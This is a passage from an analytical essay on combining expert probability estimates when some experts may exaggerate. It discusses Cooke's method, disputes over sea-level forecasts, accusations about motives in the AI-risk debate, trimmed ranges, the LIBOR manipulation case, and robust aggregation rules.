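SSHAC is designed to represent the views of a scientific community. Another approach gives more weight to the experts who do best on test questions. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version, and Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall used it in 2013 to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels by 2100.

In Cooke's method, each expert answers test questions to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, the expert gives three figures, which he thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If he judges his own uncertainty well, about 18 of the true answers to 20 questions should lie between his lowest and highest figures. One score measures how well the true answers fit these probabilities, and another rewards narrow ranges. The expert's weight depends on the product of the two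 scores, and the organisers can give him no weight if his first score is too low.

Bamber and Aspinall's pooled median was 29 cm, and their 95th percentile was 84 cm. Planners often use the 95th percentile as a reasonable worst case. In 2015, Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal objected that the 84 cm figure hid how strongly the experts disagreed. They reanalysed the same answers with a method that was less sensitive to outliers and showed the disagreement. Their high-end estimate was 53 cm, with an interquartile range of 38 to 77 cm across the experts. They also showed that the 84 cm figure depended on assumptions the experts had not been asked about, such as the shape of the probability distributions.

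A single expert can determine the pooled 95th percentile. Suppose ten experts have equal weight, and one expects a much greater rise than the others, so that his whole distribution lies above theirs. The top 5% of the pooled distribution is then the top half of his, so the pooled 95th percentile is his median. If he had half the weight because of good test results, it would be his 90th percentile. He would have little effect, however, on the median of the ten experts' own 95th percentiles.

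Bamber and Aspinall, with Cooke, defended their approach in 2016, and de Vries and van de Wal responded. The underlying disagreement is about the purpose of a panel. Someone who wants the best available forecast has reason to favour experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty, even if they are outnumbered. But replacing the panel's answers with one figure hides how far the field agrees, which some people want a panel to show.

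Both high-end figures came from the same answers, so the 31 cm difference is due entirely to the analysts' choices. A town that would raise its sea wall if the high-end figure passed 60 cm would raise it under the first analysis but wait under the second. Neither result shows that an expert exaggerated, and Cooke's test questions could not detect exaggeration.

### Accusations about AI risk

People on both sides of the AI debate have openly accused others of bad motives. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fears of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of similar lobbying. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, replied to Ng that he had left Google to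 speak freely about the danger.

Others say that companies play the danger down. The physicist Max Tegmark told the *Guardian* in May 2024 that the industry had distracted the world from the risk of extinction, and compared this to the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. In June, current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote in an open letter that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

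The same company could gain from overstating the risk or from understating it. Strict rules may burden its smaller rivals more than itself, but they may also delay its products. A decision-maker therefore cannot tell which way to adjust an expert's estimate just from knowing that the expert works for an AI company.

No published study appears to have measured how much such motives change experts' estimates. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament does not measure this effect, because the two groups also differed in what they knew and why they had entered their fields. Hinton's resignation is some evidence that he is sincere, but it is little help in judging whether other experts are.

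An experiment could help show whether experts exaggerate when policymakers will see their estimates. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a panel of AI experts that legislators will see the panel's highest estimate, tell the other half that nobody outside the study will see any individual answer, and compare the two groups' estimates. The average difference would show how much the audience matters, but not which experts exaggerated.

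## Limiting what one report can do while keeping a range

A decision-maker who values the range but distrusts its ends can trim it by dropping the k highest and k lowest reports and keeping every probability between the lowest and highest that remain. In the running example, dropping one report at each end leaves a range from 0.5% to 2%. The range stays the same even if the fifth expert reports 100%, and maxmin selects inaction.

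The fifth expert's colleagues can still move the upper bound a little. If the expert who believes 2% reports 100%, the decision-maker drops that report and the bound rises to the fifth expert's honest 3%, but no higher. More generally, suppose the decision-maker drops the k highest reports. If at most k experts exaggerate, at least one of the k + 1 highest reports is honest, so the upper bound can't exceed the highest honest report. Pushing the bound to an arbitrary figure takes k + 1 experts.

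Those experts don't have to conspire, since two advocates who each report 100% for their own reasons can defeat a k of 1. The decision-maker therefore has to guess how many advocates are on her panel, not just how many are colluding.

Trimming also makes the policy depend less on the size of the panel. In the earlier example, where 2% of a field sincerely put the probability above 4%, two of them must now be on the panel to trigger precaution. The chance that a random panel includes at least two is 0.4% for five experts and 26% for fifty, down from 10% and 64% when one was enough. She can reduce this dependence further by dropping a fixed share of the reports, such as a tenth at each end. As the panel grows, the upper bound then settles near the figure that a tenth of the field exceeds.

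### What trimming costs

Suppose the fifth expert honestly reports a probability of 10%, and he is right. With the full range, the decision-maker chooses precaution, at an expected cost of 7. With the trimmed range, she sees an upper bound of 2% and chooses inaction, at an expected cost of 10. Trimming raises her expected cost by 3, which is more than the price of precaution, and leaves the probability of catastrophe at 10% instead of 5%.

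Exaggeration harms her less in this example. If the true probability is 1% and a false report leads her to take precaution, her expected loss rises by 1.5, from 1 to 2.5. Needless precaution can never add more than 2 to her expected loss, while ignoring a sound warning adds more as the danger grows, up to 48.

Trimming also helps anyone who wants to hide a danger. If two experts believe 5% and 6% and the rest believe less than 4%, the trimmed upper bound is 5% and the decision-maker takes precautions. If either of the two reports 3.9% instead, the bound falls below the threshold. With the full range, the other's honest report would have been enough to trigger precautions.

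Trimming helps more under Bewley's rule with inaction as the default. On the alarmed panel, whose members believe the probability of catastrophe is 5% to 12%, one false report of 3.9% blocked precaution. If the decision maker drops the lowest report, the lower bound stays above 4% and a single expert can no longer block precaution.

However, some experts would object to bets based on the trimmed range. A group using it will pay up to 0.5 for a ticket worth 100 in a catastrophe, which the expert who believes the probability is 0.1% considers too much. It will also sell such a ticket for 2, which the expert who believes the probability is 3% considers too little. Elkin's argument for the full range was that no member would object to the group's buying or selling price.

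### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an interest-rate benchmark that determined payments on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day, a panel of banks stated the rates at which they could borrow from other banks. Until February 2011 the US dollar panel had 16 members, and the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight.

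The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012) to Barclays describes how the bank's derivatives traders, who gained or lost money when LIBOR moved, asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's LIBOR figures to make them higher or lower. The British regulator found at least 173 such requests for dollar LIBOR between January 2005 and May 2009. It checked 111 against what Barclays submitted, and about 70% of the submissions were consistent with the request. It fined Barclays £59.5 million, and the American futures regulator, the CFTC (2012), ordered the bank to pay $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reporting.

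Some traders wanted Barclays to be "kicked out" of the average. This could still help them, because a discarded report affects which other reports count. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) gives an example from the Australian dollar panel, where the calculation dropped the highest and lowest of seven submissions and averaged the other five. If the lowest bank had matched the highest instead, a submission of 4.03% would have replaced one of 3.99% in the average, raising the benchmark by 0.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

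Eisl and colleagues repeated this calculation for three benchmarks over about 1,900 days.

| Benchmark | Banks on the panel in June 2012 | Average effect of one bank | Average effect of three banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 basis points | 3.47 basis points |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 basis points | 1.50 basis points |
| Euribor (the euro equivalent) | 43 | 0.17 basis points | 0.54 basis points |

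Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it could make or lose €68 million for each basis point of movement. Replacing the trimmed mean with the median would have reduced the effect of manipulation by about a third.

How far banks could move LIBOR also depended on how much their honest submissions differed. Three banks could move dollar LIBOR by an average of 0.16 basis points before July 2007 and by 2.15 afterwards, when the financial crisis had spread the submissions further apart. A trimmed range has the same weakness, because a false report moves its bound to the next report, which may be far away when experts disagree most.

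The manipulation was hard to see in the submitted rates. In March 2006 a Barclays submitter told a trader that he would submit a rate one basis point below the rate he should have posted. The highest and lowest dollar submissions were about 12 basis points apart on an average day, and banks changed rank so often that Eisl and colleagues considered it virtually impossible to prove manipulation from the submissions alone. The evidence against Barclays came from emails, instant messages and telephone calls.

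Trimming did not protect against coordination between banks or a bias that many of them shared. Barclays traders made at least 63 requests to traders at other banks, mostly about Euribor. During the crisis, journalists took high submissions as a sign that a bank was in trouble, so Barclays managers told staff to submit lower figures. Barclays believed that other banks were already submitting rates that were too low. When most of a panel is biased in the same direction, dropping the extremes removes the more accurate reports.

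The University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) reports that the benchmarks would remain open to collusion even after the reforms planned for that year. Regulators could at least ask banks for records of actual loans and compare them with their submissions, but no such records exist for checking the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe.

### Limiting an expert's weight

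Crès and colleagues let the decision-maker choose which weightings of the experts she accepts, so she could refuse any weighting that gives one expert more than, say, 30%. The fifth expert's report would still affect the upper bound but could no longer set it alone.

| Method | Range with honest reports | Fifth report that produces precaution | Choice if he honestly reports 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
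| Full range | 0.1% to 3% | Above 4% | Precaution |
| Drop one report at each end | 0.5% to 2% | None | Inaction |
| No expert has more than 30% of the weight | 0.68% to 1.85% | Above about 10.2% | Inaction |

The cap on weights works badly for honest experts. If the fifth expert sincerely reports 10%, the upper bound is 3.95%, just short of the threshold. He could tip the decision by reporting 11%, so the cap gives him a reason to exaggerate that he did not have under the full range. The cap also does not stop an advocate who is willing to report 100%. Lowering it would not solve this, because even with equal weights each of the five experts has 20%, and 20% of 100% is far above the threshold.

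She could instead fix the width of the range herself. Basili discusses a method from robust statistics called epsilon-contamination, which mixes a central probability with a small share, epsilon, of any other probability. The share represents how wrong she thinks the central figure might be. If she takes the median of 1% as the centre and sets epsilon at 2%, her range runs from 0.98% to 2.98%. Experts' reports can move the median but can't widen the range. However, her choice of epsilon then largely determines the policy. If she sets it above about 3%, the range crosses the threshold and she takes precaution, even though no expert has given her a reason to.

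Basili and Chateauneuf (2013), in *Aggregation of coherent experts opinion*, confine caution to the worst outcomes. Their decision-maker starts from the range that all the experts' intervals share. She is pessimistic about catastrophic losses, optimistic about windfall gains, and uses the centre of the shared range for everything in between. If that range is 2% to 3%, she treats the probability of catastrophe as 3% when she is pessimistic about the worst 5% of outcomes, but as 2.5% when she is pessimistic about only the worst 1%.

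An advocate who insists on 50% to 100% would leave no common range. Basili and Chateauneuf would then ask the experts to widen their intervals, which gives a stubborn expert some power over more accommodating colleagues.

The statistician Leonard Savage described the temptation to adjust an expert's figures after deciding that the expert is an optimist or a pessimist. If the expert suspects this, Savage warned, he and the person adjusting his figures may both be "on the escalator to perdition". A cap or trimming rule that is announced in advance and applies to everyone at least avoids that suspicion.

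### Letting the stakes decide which views count

Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposed replacing the single range with a series of ranges, each inside the next. A wider range stands for beliefs the decision-maker holds with more confidence, because fewer statements are true of every probability in it. The higher the stakes, the more confidence she requires, and so the wider the range she uses. With maxmin, she values an act *f* at

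V(f) = min over p in D(f) of E_p[u(f)],

where D(f) is the range she considers appropriate to the stakes of that act.

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, compares the ranges to circles of scientists, with the leading figures at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers, and eventually the whole community. Agreement among the leading figures may be enough for a small decision, but for a grave one the decision-maker relies only on what everyone accepts.

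In the running example, she might use the median for small decisions, the trimmed range of 0.5% to 2% for larger ones, and the full range when a mistake could be disastrous. An outlying view like the fifth expert's would then affect only her high-stakes decisions, which answers the complaint that maxmin is too cautious about small matters. But she would use the full range for a possible catastrophe, so a report of 4.1% would still lead her to take precautions. Advocates would also gain a reason to exaggerate how much is at stake.

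The rule requires her to give up some consistency, since she may accept odds on a one-dollar bet that she would refuse on a million-dollar one. Hill sees nothing irrational in this, and argues that nobody could exploit it by selling her a set of bets that together are sure to lose. Another attraction is that experts supply the series of ranges, while the official decides how much confidence each kind of decision requires. If she decides that before seeing any reports, she can't be accused of choosing a range to get the answer she wants.

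Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, extends the approach to combining several people's confidence. When their beliefs conflict, each person sets aside those held with less confidence until the remaining beliefs are consistent. A person can therefore count for more on some questions than on others. Hill's example is a central bank committee with a labour-market specialist and a property specialist. Each thinks a rise in interest rates has a 90% chance of doing little harm in their own field and a 10% chance in the other's, and they agree that the chance of little harm in both fields is 9%. Any weighted average of their opinions also gives 9%, but trusting each specialist in their own field would give a much higher figure.

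A panel on pandemics could similarly take a virologist's warning about a new virus seriously without accepting their guesses about how governments would respond. But Hill assumes that the experts are honest and well-intentioned. If the decision-maker judged each expert's confidence by what that expert said, an advocate could claim to be very sure and leave the others to compromise.

### Rules for a known share of adversaries

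Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, drop the assumption that all experts are honest and suppose that the decision-maker knows how many are hostile. Each honest expert receives a signal for or against an event and reports it. The hostile experts know the truth, see everyone else's reports and can coordinate. Guo and Kong look for the rule for combining reports that has the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse the rule does than someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how the experts' signals are related.

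If a forecast is penalised by its distance from the outcome, and adversaries are a small enough share of the experts, the best rule with k adversaries is to drop the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest. For example, if there are 20 experts, including two adversaries, and eight reports favour the event, the rule drops two reports in favour and two against. That leaves six of 16 in favour, so the forecast is 37.5%.

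The limit on the share of adversaries depends on how informative the experts' signals are. When the event is as likely as not and each signal is right 70% of the time, the limit is two sevenths of the panel, or about 29%, by Guo and Kong's formulas. The worst-case regret rises from 0.30 with no adversaries to 0.34 when they are a tenth of the panel, 0.40 when they are a fifth, and 0.50 at the limit. At the limit, she could do equally well by ignoring the experts, and beyond it, ignoring them is the best she can do.

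This is a good reason to trim when the questions are ordinary and the panel is mostly honest, but a weaker one for rare catastrophes. The model assumes that a single signal in favour makes the event more likely than not, and no one expert's evidence does that when the probabilities are around 1%. The model also produces one number instead of a range. The decision-maker must also know roughly how many adversaries (k) there are, because the regret grows with the error in her estimate.

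Under a squared penalty, which suits probability forecasts better, she needs to know even more. If she knows the event's prior probability but not how reliable the experts are, she minimizes her worst-case regret by reporting that prior and ignoring the panel.

Guo and Kong also consider experts who report probabilities. Suppose one expert may know the truth for certain while the other honest experts know only the prior. A single adversary can then report the opposite of what the informed expert says. The decision-maker sees one report of 100% and one of zero, can't tell which to believe, and can do no better than 50%, no matter how they combine the reports.

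In that case, a range would run from 0 to 100%, so it would at least contain the true probability, and a decision-maker using maxmin would act on the warning. But they would do the same if the expert reporting 100% were the liar.

### Choosing and questioning the panel

Since no formula can distinguish an honest warning from a lie, the decision-maker may do better to control who reports and what they must submit with the number. She could appoint a standing panel of fifty before anyone knows the question, then draw five members at random for each question. A camp with one person on the panel would have only a 10% chance of having him drawn for a given question, whereas his place would be certain if the camp could nominate him after learning the question.

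A panel chosen in advance may lack expertise, because the people who know most about a new danger often chose to study it because they were worried about it, and the panel may include none of them. A panel whose membership is public and stable also gives outsiders time to find ways to influence its members. When Barclays was on the panel of banks whose submissions set dollar LIBOR, at least 12 of the requests it received for particular submissions came from former Barclays employees who had moved to other banks.

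She could also require every expert to publish the reasoning behind their number, much as the seismic hazard committee asked for full documentation. This makes a report of 100% hard to defend. It is less effective against a report of 4.1%, which an advocate can reach by choosing the higher of two plausible values at each step. The requirement may also discourage an expert whose worry rests on long experience that is hard to explain, or on information that is dangerous to publish.

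Publishing experts' names with their estimates can distort what they report. LIBOR submissions appeared each day under the banks' names, and this publicity led Barclays to shade its figures. An expert on catastrophes who fears looking like an alarmist, or like an apologist for industry, may do the same. Anonymity removes that pressure, but it also removes the risk to reputation, which is one of the few things that restrain an advocate when nobody can score his forecast. Basili notes that Delphi, a method in which experts usually revise anonymous estimates over several rounds, and similar procedures still suffer from strategic manipulation, self-censorship and pressure to conform.

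A reasonable compromise is to publish the reports and reasoning without names, while the organiser keeps a record of who wrote each report and what financial interests they have. This works only if the field is large enough that colleagues can't recognise one another's arguments.

### When to leave the range untrimmed

Defenders of the full range can point out that trimming removes the report that a cautious decision-maker consulted the panel to get. If most experts rely on the same evidence and it misleads them, an expert who has noticed something else will look like an outlier. The decision-maker can accept some needless precautions to avoid missing that expert's warning. Critics of the full range can reply that if the panel usually contains an advocate for precaution, she will take precautions whatever the evidence, so consulting the panel doesn't help her decide.

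A simple model shows when each side is right. Let d be the chance that a grave danger exists and exactly one honest expert has recognised it. Otherwise the true probability of catastrophe is low, and no honest expert reports more than 4%. Each of the n experts, apart from the one who has recognised a danger, independently has a chance a of being an advocate who reports above 4% regardless. Let A be the loss from needless precaution and B the loss from ignoring a sound warning.

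Dropping one report at each end changes the decision only when exactly one report is above 4%. If there are two, she takes precaution either way. The full range is better when

n × a < (d ÷ (1 − d)) × (B ÷ A).

The left side is the expected number of advocates on a panel facing no such danger. The right side is the odds that there is a danger only one expert has seen, multiplied by the ratio of the two losses. The table assumes that d is 10% and that the probability of catastrophe is 1% when there is no such danger, so A is 1.5.

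| Probability of catastrophe if the warning is sound | Loss from ignoring it (B) | Largest share of advocates for which the full range is better, panel of 5 | Panel of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 8 | 12% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 23 | 34% | 3.4% |

With a small panel and a very grave danger, she should keep the outlier even if a third of her experts are advocates. With a panel of fifty and a moderate danger, she should not keep it if even one expert in two hundred is an advocate. Sincerely mistaken experts count toward these proportions too, since a false alarm does her the same harm whatever its motive.

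The losses also depend on the precaution. If precaution could itself cause a catastrophe, A may be as large as B, and the argument for keeping a lone warning becomes much weaker. The argument is also weaker for an official who hears about many different dangers. She loses at most 2 by taking one needless precaution, but if each of fifty proposed catastrophes has its own advocate, she could lose 100 and be no safer.

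She could use the trimmed range to set the policy and investigate any report outside it, rather than simply obeying or discarding a lone warning. With the first row's figures and a panel of five where each expert has a 5% chance of being an advocate, a lone report above 4% has about a 31% chance of being sound. She loses 1.04 on average if she always heeds such reports and 0.92 if she always ignores them. An inquiry that could establish whether the report was sound before the danger arrived would therefore be worth up to 0.92, nearly half the cost of precaution. It would have to examine the expert's evidence, as the Department of Energy did with ground-motion expert 5, because she couldn't tell from the expert's motives whether the report was right.
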